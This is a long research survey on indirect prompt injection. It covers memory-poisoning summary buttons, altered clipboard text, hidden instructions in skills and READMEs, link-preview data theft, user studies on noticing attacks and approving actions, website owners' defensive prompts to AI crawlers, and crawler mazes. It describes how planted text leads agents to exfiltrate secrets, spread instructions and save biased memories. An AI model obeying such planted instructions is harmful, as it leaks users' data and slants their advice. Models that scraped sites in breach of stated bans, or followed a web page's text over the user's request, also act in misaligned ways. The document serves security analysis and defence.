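A high figure in the last column is mostly what an operator wants, since an assistant that ignored its user's requests would be useless. But the model can't detect whether the user wrote the request, so training against injections in tool results gives little protection once a carrier has moved the text into a user message. The gap between the rates for tool results and user messages is small for DeepSeek V3.2, which followed most instructions in tool results, and very large for Opus 4.7 and the Gemini models, which followed hardly any.

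Sehwag and colleagues focused mainly on the agent's question. In one of their tasks, the user asks when their next class is and the agent has to ask which class. The answer is "yoga", and the attacker wants the agent to email everyone the user is meeting that day. Models asked a question in 54% to 81% of the tasks, and the middle column covers only those tasks.

Asking a question might make a model more trusting in general, or the answer itself might be the weak point. To separate the two, the researchers also put the instruction in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose by 33.3 percentage points in all:

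33.3 = 5.0 + 28.3

The rise was 5.0 when the instruction stayed in a tool result and a further 28.3 when it moved to the answer, so the answer was this model's main weakness.

The agent's software can reduce this weakness by passing the user's answer to the model as the output of a tool for asking the user, as in the table, instead of as a user message. When the answer arrived as a user message, the attack's success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.3% for Opus 4.7 and from 63.1% to 90.6% for Kimi K2.5. With the tool, Opus completed almost as many of its users' tasks under attack (82.9%) as it did after a harmless answer (84.0%).

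Sehwag and colleagues suggest that a planted instruction could get into a user's answer when the user looks up the missing detail in a document, calendar entry or email that an attacker has altered, and passes on more than the detail. In the experiment, a language model, not a person, wrote the replies and worked each instruction into what looked like a casual message. Someone whose agent asks which class they mean will probably just type "yoga". A user who copies a long set of payment details from an email might well include a planted line, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

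The researchers think their rates are underestimates because real clarifications are often longer, which leaves more room for an instruction. That may be true in their other scenarios, such as when an agent asks its question in a shared Slack channel where anyone can reply. But for answers that a person types, the rates are more likely to overstate the danger.

### A summary button that writes to the assistant's memory

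The best field evidence of users unknowingly carrying planted instructions concerns marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft published a review of links to AI assistants its security researchers had seen in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably. The companies were real businesses, including health and financial services companies and one security vendor.

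Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". In these cases the button did more than its label promised:

1. The company writes a complete request into a link to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Perplexity. Most major assistants accept requests in this form.
2. The user clicks the button, and the assistant opens with the request already in the input box. Microsoft describes the request as running automatically. If an assistant waits for the user to press Enter, the user has a chance to read it first.
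3. The model receives a user message asking for a summary of the page, which the user wants, and asking it to remember the company as a trusted source, which the user probably hasn't noticed.
4. If the model complies and the assistant has a memory feature, it saves the second part as a fact or preference.
5. Weeks later, the user asks for advice on a related subject. The assistant treats the saved entry as the user's own preference and may recommend the company.

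Microsoft's count covers only attempts at the first step, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved anything or whether any recommendation changed. In a demonstration with an invented website, the researchers clicked such a button and then found the site among the assistant's saved memories, so the first four steps can work. But they note that results differ between assistants and change over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurs in Copilot.

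The review also leaves the scale of the practice uncertain. Microsoft calls it widespread, but the researchers found only 31 companies doing it. They looked only at links in email, so they would have missed any button that nobody had emailed. The practice could spread quickly, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and website plugins are also available. Their sellers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

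Most of the requests were for little more than trust or future citations, though the most aggressive put a whole paragraph of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft warns that even a modest request could matter when the subject is health or money. It also suggests that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust comments that strangers post there. This is plausible, but Microsoft did not test it.

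### Altered clipboard text

Pasting copied text is an older route. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes an April 2023 demonstration by Roman Samoilenko, whose web page detected when a visitor copied text and added an instruction to the end of it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without rereading it, the instruction became part of their message.

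The instruction made ChatGPT put data from the conversation into the address of a one-pixel image, so loading the image sent the data to Samoilenko's server. EchoLeak and Zenity's attack used the same method to send data out two years later. OpenAI began to block the method in December 2023, eight months after the demonstration.

This attack is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI's fix dealt only with the image, not the clipboard, and an author who only wants to slant an answer does not need an image. There are no figures for how many people would have pasted the text without noticing.

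### Files, skills and project templates

Zenity's attack on ChatGPT began when a user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Uploaded text does not always carry the user's full authority, because an application can label a file separately from the user's message. But the user can grant that authority by telling the assistant to follow the file's instructions. Chang and colleagues classify an attack on Claude's computer-use feature in which the user asks Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and some of those instructions are malicious.

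Users give even more authority to a skill, a set of written instructions they install to teach an agent a kind of task. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, someone took a genuine skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a user ran the skill in Claude, the hidden text directed Claude to run a command of the attacker's choice. Invisible characters are harder to find than white text because most programs don't display them.

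Developers can also pass planted instructions to one another. *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025), published in September by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes an attack called CopyPasta that uses a project's README, the file that introduces the project to new developers. A README can contain comments that are visible in the raw file but not in the formatted version most people read.

In Yeung's test, a template project contained a hidden comment, disguised as a software licence, that instructed AI agents to copy it into every file they created or edited. A developer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to build a new project from the template. Cursor wrote a new README with the same hidden comment and added a line of code that contacted HiddenLayer's website. Anyone who used the new project with a similar agent could have spread the instruction further, and they would have received it from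 a colleague instead of a stranger.

Yeung attributes the result partly to the disguise. Many real licences require developers to keep a notice in copied files, so it makes sense for coding assistants to follow them. He also formatted the comment to resemble a user's request. Three other tools, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, copied the text too.

The report gives no success rates and no example of CopyPasta spreading outside a test. Yeung also acknowledges that the attack is easy to notice because it changes many files at once. Some tools show the comment to the user, and a developer who reviews the proposed changes may notice the same strange text in every file. An attacker who wanted the instruction to spread unnoticed would have to make it copy itself less often.

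Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research showing that developers commonly copy skills and adapt their working instructions. An instruction hidden in a popular skill could therefore reach many people who never visited the original source.

### Links that an assistant reads automatically

Sharing a link can carry planted instructions into an assistant if the software fetches a preview, which usually contains the page's title and a description the user may never see.

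Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* with an agent they built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model running on their own computers. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The software fetched the page and added it to the context, where the researchers had also placed a secret such as an API key. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address, supposedly to check the connection.

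They varied where on the page the instruction was (title, description, body or link text), whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

| What the instruction asked for | Runs | Runs in which a request reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|
| The whole secret at once | 240 | 238 (99%) |
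| The secret in four pieces | 240 | 185 (77%) |
| Total | 480 | 423 (88%) |

In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the planted text caused the requests. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user contained no sign of the attack.

The 88% counts contacts with the server, which is slightly different from counting stolen secrets. The first request contained all or part of the secret in 97% of runs when the agent was told to send it whole, and in 26% when it was told to send it in four pieces. Lan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that splitting a secret helps an attacker avoid detection, but some of the requests may have contained nothing useful. They also report that the share falls to 16% when they count the first three requests instead of the first. This must be an error, because counting more requests cannot lower the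 share.

The researchers deliberately made the attack easy. The model was small, its standing instructions contained little beyond the format for using tools, and the secret was already in the context. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The leading models in *ASPI* obeyed almost no instructions in tool results, which is evidence against this.

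The experiment shows that a page can use text hidden from the reader to steal data from a weakly protected agent. The paper also warns that just mentioning an article might cause an assistant to fetch it, but the simulated user asked for a summary every time, so the experiment does not show that sharing a link without comment is as dangerous.

### Whether users notice

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether people spot a planted instruction before they paste or upload it. People often found the known cases in academic papers and court filings by luck, as when a court employee noticed too much white space. The evidence is better on whether people notice afterwards that something has gone wrong.

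Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each with an agent the researchers had set up to be manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak information and delete the evidence. Participants believed they were testing a useful product. Afterwards they answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing something.

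Everyone saw one of three warnings:

- **A disclaimer at the start.** Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%.
- **A small reminder beside every answer.** They noticed something in 20.0%.
- **An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.** They noticed something in 25.0% and described the attack correctly in 17.2%.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks, because elsewhere they class 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. They also give two different sets of sizes for the three groups, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable. Even so, most people missed most of the attacks under every warning.

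Technical expertise did not help. In the group with only a disclaimer, technical professionals noticed something 6.8% of the time and other users 9.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that experts can be more vulnerable, but a difference this small could easily be chance. People who were confident they could recognise problems with AI did about as well as those who were not.

The interrupting alert helped most when participants could easily check the result. It raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. For travel bookings and email, where checking took more work, the rate rose only to 15%. This fits an early warning from Greshake and colleagues that manipulation is more dangerous when the user asks about something hard to verify, such as a long document or a text in another language. However, people who saw an alert and still missed the attack often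 came to trust the agent more, because they took the alert as evidence that the product was well protected.

Some successful injections leave no sign in the agent's final answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines when this happens, which depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the planted instruction. On four models, an attack designed to make the agent return to its task produced more invisible successes than the other attacks tested. The tests covered only single requests, so a user might still discover the attack later in a longer conversation.

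### Whether users read approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. This gives a user who has carried in a planted instruction a second chance to stop it, if they read and understand the request.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They found that 64% of them often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A data thief needs an agent to read secrets or other sensitive files, which 21% often approved this way, and to use the internet or connected services, which 36% did.

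Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some actions without close review (61% against 67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of exact rates.

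In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) directly observed the decisions of 113 people who were not software professionals. In the experiment, they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and the rest wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

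The people with their own rules blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of them with participants' approval. At four rules each, the group must have had 35 members. Together they faced 245 unrequested actions, so about 60% got through. By the same calculation, people asked to approve each action individually let through about 40%.

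Yan's study involved no attacker, and some participants may have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked. But a planted instruction would produce the same kind of request, and many users will approve an action that looks useful, whoever suggested it.

Approval requests often give users little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, and some ask for permission with no context, which leaves the user "essentially guessing". Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, found that people mostly understand an agent through what they can see and review, and are much less sure what it does with their data. They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may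 be tired of being asked.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, most of which do not suggest an attacker was involved. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a command to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script. Cline's agent had the same problem when it installed a package, but there was no person to ask.

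### What a careful user can check

Microsoft advises people to check a link's full address before clicking, to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as downloaded programs, and to be wary of words such as "remember" in a copied prompt. It also recommends reviewing the assistant's saved memories and deleting any that look unfamiliar. How much this advice helps depends on how the planted instructions reach the assistant.

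| Route | What the user can inspect | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Link with a ready-made request | The address, the request in the chat and the saved memory | Little, if the user looks |
| Pasted text | The text in the input box | A line inside a long passage, or invisible characters |
| Uploaded or forwarded file | The page as displayed | White or tiny text |
| Link with a preview | The page in a browser | Metadata and code comments |
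| Skill or project file | The formatted or raw file | Comments in the formatted view, invisible characters in both |
| Answer to an agent's question | The user's own reply | Little, unless they paste a long passage |

The advice is good for ready-made links. A user who has clicked one can read the request in their own conversation and check their saved memories in a minute. The advice is useful because it still works after the click, and few people will inspect every link beforehand.

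For files and previews, the advice is essentially to avoid anything from an unfamiliar source. Following it would defeat the purpose of an assistant, since people often want a summary because they haven't read the document. It also would not protect them from instructions planted in familiar sources, such as a colleague's README or the comment section of a trusted site. Users could search a file's extracted text for odd passages, but hardly anyone will do so before every upload.

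Li and colleagues think that just telling people to be careful is ineffective, because someone who has delegated a task is thinking about whether it is finished, not whether it is safe. They recommend practice with simulated attacks instead. Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack after seeing one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. This is weak evidence that training would work, because they were only stating an intention and most participants noticed nothing. Training also can't help people see instructions hidden in invisible text.

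### Who is responsible?

A person is usually to blame for harm only if they could reasonably have known about it and avoided it. A user who uploads a document with instructions hidden in white text doesn't meet that condition. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which users with no harmful intent set off an attack by using an agent for its intended purpose. It makes little sense to call users careless when ordinary use is enough to cause the harm.

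Users who unknowingly carry planted instructions can still be responsible for other choices. A reviewer who agreed not to use AI and then uploaded a paper to a chatbot broke a promise, whether or not the paper contained a hidden instruction. A developer who lets an agent run any command without asking has accepted a risk, and the employer shares that risk if the agent runs on its systems. But the developer's alternative was to answer hundreds of approval requests that explained very little, and that should count when judging the choice.

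Whoever planted the instruction is mainly responsible. For the summary buttons, that party should be fairly easy to identify, because the request names the company that benefits. The companies could have labelled their buttons honestly, for instance as "summarise this page and remember us". Some employees may not have known what their buttons did, since a plugin can write the request for them. That might excuse the employee who installed the plugin, but a company should know what instructions its website sends to visitors' assistants.

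Operators share the responsibility because they decide how much a user can do by accident. They choose whether a link can start a request before the user has read it, whether pasted text is marked as pasted, and whether a message can change the assistant's memory without confirmation. Each safeguard has drawbacks, and more confirmations could add to the fatigue that makes people stop reading them. Confirming memory changes still seems worthwhile, because assistants save memories much less often than they run commands, and a user can easily judge a question such as whether to remember a particular company as a trusted source.

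## Instructions website owners address to AI crawlers and agents

The companies behind the summary buttons want assistants to remember them, but many other website owners want AI systems to stay away from their pages or reuse them only on certain terms. Some now write defensive prompts because the usual requests often don't work.

### Why owners look beyond robots.txt

Website owners usually address crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages each crawler may fetch. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) notes that an owner who doesn't know a bot exists can ban it only by banning every bot. Owners have still used the file more since ChatGPT appeared. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counts 143 bots that some sites once allowed but have explicitly banned since November 2022.

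AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an assistant opens a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a person started the visit. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for these visits. xAI's documentation does not cover them.

Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two of their own websites, with a separate tag in each address to show which service was visiting (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it. The test sites barred nobody, so the study recorded no service breaking a rule, but a fetcher that never reads the rules is unlikely to follow them. OpenAI seems to have changed its practice,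 since in the 2024 tests in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), ChatGPT's assistant requested the file first and stayed away if the file barred it.

Traffic records suggest that AI visitors often ignore robots.txt, though the figures are hard to compare. Most come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers and so benefits from showing that robots.txt fails. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the share was 30%, according to Digiday. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives a lower figure for the first half of 2026, but it covers only Europe and leaves out training crawlers, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect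 robots.txt directives*, found that bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, so robots.txt is least effective for the owners who most want to keep bots out.

An agent may also fetch pages with a general-purpose tool, which leaves the model to decide whether to look for a site's rules. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gave six models such a tool and asked them to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that ban scraping. Five of the models almost never complied with the ban, and Grok 4.2 complied 11% of the time. The standard was demanding, because 1,024 of the sites state their ban only in their terms of service. But an agent that obeyed every robots.txt file and read no terms would still have complied 37% of the time. A comparison group of 180 people complied about as rarely as the models.

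Claude Opus 4.6 was among the five, although Anthropic's own fetcher checks robots.txt. The two probably behave differently because Anthropic built the check into its fetching software, which Imperial and colleagues did not use. A company's policy on robots.txt is therefore weak evidence of how agents that other people build on its models will behave.

The models complied much more often when the user's request included the text of the site's rules, which alone raised compliance to between 74% and 84% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude. The table shows the results when the user added a legal warning to that text, and when the user instead told the model to ignore the rules.

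| Model | Complied, with the rules and a legal warning | Complied, when told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Under the same instruction, Claude also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that have no ban, so its 99.7% is less impressive than it looks. Apart from Claude's, the results suggest that many current models will respect an owner's wishes when a user passes them on. Website owners use defensive prompts to try to get the same result without the user's help.

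### What the prompts say and how they should work

**Refusal and copyright notices** tell a model not to reveal, reuse or train on a page. Some also dictate the assistant's reply, such as telling the user to visit the website instead. The copyright notices appeared on relatively few sites, and Khodayari and colleagues think larger publishers may have written many of them. A notice can affect an answer only if a model reads it while answering. A crawler that collects training data may just store the page, and the notice then works only if someone at the company honours it.

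**Orders to return nonsense** are meant to make a scraper's visit worthless. The scraper may use a model to extract names or prices from thousands of pages, and the resulting data is useless if the model returns random numbers instead. An order to repeat a phrase forever is meant to fill the model's context and could also run up the scraper's bill.

**Questions that make a bot identify itself** contain an instruction for any AI to include a particular word in what it writes. Owners put them in forms, forums, support chats and sign-up pages, and some employers use them to find applicants who apply through an agent. The assistant sends its text back to the site, so the owner can search that text for the word, as ICML's organisers did with reviews. The other three kinds of instruction give the owner no such feedback.

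In **guidance for summaries**, owners ask the assistant to add something, such as the context Google found some of them requesting. A model can use this information without treating it as an order, and the user usually benefits too. But owners can also use such guidance to promote themselves. The owner of one site in Khodayari and colleagues' collection calls it the authoritative source on its subject and tells models to trust no other.

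### Headers, metadata and hidden text

Website owners can put prompts in the HTTP headers sent with pages and with other files, such as images. These headers have no agreed standard, but Khodayari and colleagues found only nine header names in use, and one of them, X-AI, accounted for 83% of the header instructions. A few owners addressed particular products by using names such as X-ChatGPT.

Metadata is part of the page itself, so it is more likely than a header to reach the model. Some owners have invented their own metadata tags, named "llm-directive" or "ai-directive". A few put instructions in files that crawlers routinely fetch, such as sitemap.xml, which lists a site's pages.

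The best place for a website owner's instructions depends on the assistant. *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (Zhong, Kafai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT models followed instructions in metadata, while Gemini followed them only in the body of the page, where they were written in transparent text. Position in the page's code mattered even more. A notice at the top worked up to 100% of the time, one in the middle 15% to 25%, and one at the bottom 5% to 10%.

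Chen and colleagues found other ways a notice can go unread. None of the services they tested read text that appears only after a script has run, and xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered questions from stored copies of pages, so a new or corrected notice could take from half an hour to more than a day to take effect.

### An experiment that raised refusals from 2.5% to 88.6%

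Zhong and colleagues ran the most detailed test of refusal notices. They built ten websites about invented people, put copies on two hosting services, and added two real homepages with their owners' consent. They then asked four assistants about each site ten times.

The researchers improved the notice in stages. A language model wrote it, and the researchers tested it on an assistant, then gave the writing model the result along with suggestions. The first version was an ordinary privacy notice. The second specified the assistant's reply, and the third repeated the main rules in stricter language. The table shows how often each assistant refused to reveal what was on the page.

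| Assistant | Ordinary notice, first host | Dictated reply, first host | Dictated reply, second host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 0% | 87.5% | No result |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0% | 70% | 100% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 2.5% to 88.6%, matches the averages of the first two columns:

(0 + 10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.5

(97 + 100 + 87.5 + 70) ÷ 4 = 88.6

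Each assistant counts equally, although Gemini could open only the two real homepages. The large rise shows how much the dictated reply matters. The later version gives the model a finished answer to copy, instead of just stating a rule as an ordinary notice does.

The researchers also tested two less drastic goals. In partial masking, the assistant is allowed to reveal only certain facts, such as a person's job and research interests. GPT-4o did this at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini at least 81%. In redirection, the assistant points the user to another address. GPT-4o did so at least 93% of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so only 54% of the time on one host.

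Users could often break the defence by telling the assistant to ignore the website's policy. GPT-4o then kept refusing only 34.5% of the time on the first host, and GPT-4o mini 42.1%. The stricter third version raised GPT-4o's refusal rate above 90% in every setting. This is a success for the website owner, but it means the assistant followed a stranger's text over the user's explicit request.

Prompts also stopped models more often than robots.txt did. On the invented sites, robots.txt never worked, while prompts stopped the ordinary GPT models 95.1% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, 61.6% of the time. On the real homepages, robots.txt stopped the ordinary models 52.4% of the time and the reasoning models 22.7% of the time, while prompts stopped the reasoning models 82.5% of the time.

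All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on any from 2026. Newer tests of related prompts are mostly less encouraging for website owners. The closed models hardly ever obeyed in Khodayari and colleagues' trial, and in Andrews's trial Claude did not act on header instructions by default. However, most models obeyed ICML's request for two harmless phrases.

These results suggest that identifying words are the most likely to work on a current assistant. Orders to return nonsense are the type owners use most, but they are probably the least likely to work, because almost any assistant would have to abandon its task to obey them.

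A deeper weakness of defensive prompts is that they rely on models following instructions from web pages, a flaw that AI developers are trying to remove because criminals exploit it too. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in a tool's output have no authority, so by that standard most of the refusals that Zhong and colleagues obtained were errors. A plain notice might work better in the long run, because a developer could train a model to consider a site's terms without training it to obey web pages in general.

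### Hiding or changing the content instead

Website owners can also defend themselves without relying on the model to follow instructions, most directly by refusing to send the page. TollBit counted a 336% rise over a year in sites that block or redirect AI bots, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages that display advertising on new domains. But blocking depends on recognising the bot, which is hard with xAI's fetcher because it identifies itself as an ordinary browser and its requests came from more than a thousand networks.

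A site can also send the page in a form that people can read but a scraper can't easily use. *WebCloak*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, presents such a system to counter scrapers that use a language model, especially those that collect images. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes WebCloak's two parts as "dynamic structural obfuscation" and "semantic labyrinths". The first changes the structure of the page's code, which a scraper uses to find the items it wants. The second adds content that misleads the model. The WebCloak project page demonstrates the system on text, images and audio.

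The first part has an advantage over a prompt because even a model that ignores every planted instruction still has to find the content. The second is closer to a prompt, since it works by misleading the model. Both take more effort than pasting a line into a server's settings, and the first may not affect an agent that views the page as a person would. A cruder version loads the text with a script. This kept the text from every service Chen and colleagues tested, but it would not stop an agent that operates a real browser.

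Agents often shorten long pages before working with them, and Wang's program in *Out of Sight* (2026) disrupts this later step by adding invisible characters. The program finds harmful strings using an openly available model, then adapts them to the target with a limited number of trial queries. It caused up to 75.8% more information loss than the strongest alternative method. In two real agent systems, it lowered the accuracy of later answers by up to 59.7%.

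Wang argues that prompt injections mislead the agent more than they protect the content, and can make a page harder to read. His method assumes the scraper passes on the text without cleaning it, so software that removed invisible characters might well defeat it. The method is also worse for an innocent user than a refusal, because the assistant may give a wrong summary with no sign of a problem.

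### Attack or defence?

Khodayari and colleagues classify instructions to return nonsense as offensive, even though these instructions mainly target scrapers. An owner who has asked scrapers to stay away and then spoils their data would reasonably call that self-defence.

For refund claims, Zhang and colleagues proposed asking whether a source has authority over the decision it tries to influence. That test is more useful here than the author's motive. Website owners have a good claim to set the terms for reusing their own pages, but they have no authority over the rest of what an assistant does for its user. An order to return random numbers is therefore an injection, even if the owner has a good reason for it. The reason still affects how much blame the owner deserves. If the visitor is a bulk scraper, the order harms someone who ignored the owner's wishes. But the same text may reach an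 assistant answering one person's question, and the owner can't easily aim it only at scrapers.

Owners have two main complaints about AI visitors, the first being that AI systems take their readers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but an owner who depends on advertising still has reason to worry when an assistant repeats an article and the reader never visits the site. Refusal notices and redirection address this complaint directly.

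The other complaint is about server costs. Prompts do little to reduce them, because a model reads a prompt only after the server has sent the page. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, and no service waited when Chen and colleagues' server returned a slow-down response. Refusing to send the page may not reduce requests either, as xAI's fetcher sent between 4 and 14 when the server replied that a page was forbidden or missing.

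Users' interests count too. Someone who asks an assistant to read a page has chosen the assistant much as they would choose a browser. If the assistant declines and explains that the site objects, they can open the page themselves. If it returns nonsense, they will probably blame the assistant. Partial masking may be worse, since a short but plausible answer gives them no reason to suspect anything is missing.

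A screen reader may also read hidden prompts aloud to blind visitors. Owners can prevent this with code that hides the text from screen readers too, as Zhong and colleagues did in one of their examples. Giving the text the same color as its background does not prevent it.

An owner with a legitimate demand can usually state it openly. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) describes both a disguised and an open way to stop a harmful agent. The disguised one is an override made to look like a message from the agent's own system, and it works only if the model mistakes who wrote it. The open one is a notice that the site is for human visitors only, citing computer-misuse laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union. An owner who uses the notice is honest with the agent and its user about the demand.

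The law gives owners limited support. *Putting GenAI on Notice* says ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal, though *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research arguing that it may have legal consequences. A ban in a site's terms of service may give the owner a stronger claim, because breaking it could be a breach of contract. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent used inside its customers' accounts. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that the dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself. The injunction was only a temporary order, so the ruling does not decide whether the agent may use the site.

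All of this concerns whether a visitor may fetch a page, not whether the owner may instruct the visitor's assistant. If an owner's hidden command made someone's agent delete files, the owner's right to refuse access would be a poor excuse.

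## Traps that waste or expose AI crawlers and agents

Some website owners also set traps, which are pages or services built to waste an automated visitor's resources or make it reveal itself. Many traps don't depend on a model obeying an instruction, so they can also work on simple crawlers.

### Mazes and endless pages

In January 2025 a programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, free software that builds a maze for crawlers. A simple crawler downloads a page, then the pages it links to. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Nepenthes answers every request with a page of random links that lead back into the maze, so the crawler never runs out of new addresses, and it sends each page very slowly. The pages contain text that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes as plausible in short stretches but incoherent as a whole.

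Aaron B suggests two uses for the maze. A site owner can flood a real site with fake addresses so that a crawler is less likely to find the genuine pages, or can try to waste an AI company's computing power and disk space. The evidence that this works is Aaron B's statement that bots have hit the maze millions of times. But an AI company may not have lost much, since a large crawler downloads from many other sites at the same time, as Aaron B concedes. Outsiders can't easily check, because operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

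Iocaine, a similar program, also uses its maze to recognise visitors. Its maker told Open Source Security (2026) that each page has about a dozen links, each containing a string found nowhere outside the maze. Any visitor that later sends a request containing that string must have got the address from the maze, even if it now uses a different name.

Cloudflare began offering its customers a maze in March 2025, including those on its free plan. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes the process:

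1. A language model generates a varied list of topics, then writes pages about them. Cloudflare stores the pages in advance, so it does not have to generate one for each visit.
2. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised AI crawler, it adds links to these pages that people cannot see.
3. The crawler follows the links and spends its time on pages that have nothing to do with the site.
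4. Cloudflare assumes that no person would go four links deep, so it records such a visitor as a bot.

Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a blocked operator knows it has been caught and changes its methods. That advantage may not last, because the operator could still find out it has been caught when other sites start refusing its crawler's requests. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026, the recorded details benefit all customers who choose to block AI bots. The feature remains available, but neither page includes figures for crawlers caught or resources wasted.

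In the endless-text lure from Google's scan, a planted instruction directs AI readers to a second page that never stops sending text. Google thinks the author may have hoped to waste resources or cause a timeout. This works only if the model opens the second page and its software has no sensible limit on size or time. For example, the lure would waste few of the resources of xAI's service if the service also reads only the first 0.5 MB of that page. Google reports no cases of the lure working.

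### A fake company that attracted a billion requests

*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) gives the best public figures on how crawlers behave in an endless site. Silvers built a website for an invented company, with tens of billions of possible addresses in its archive alone. The software uses each address to choose from lists of ready-made text, so the same address always returns the same page. Silvers published a valid robots.txt file and did nothing to slow or block visitors.

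The site served a billion requests in five months. The table shows the busiest crawlers.

| Crawler | Page requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |

Silvers attributes more than 75% of requests to the top five, but these counts add up to only about 60% of a billion. GPTBot's five requests for robots.txt may also be misleading, because OpenAI's search crawler requested the file 194,888 times and the two crawlers could share a copy.

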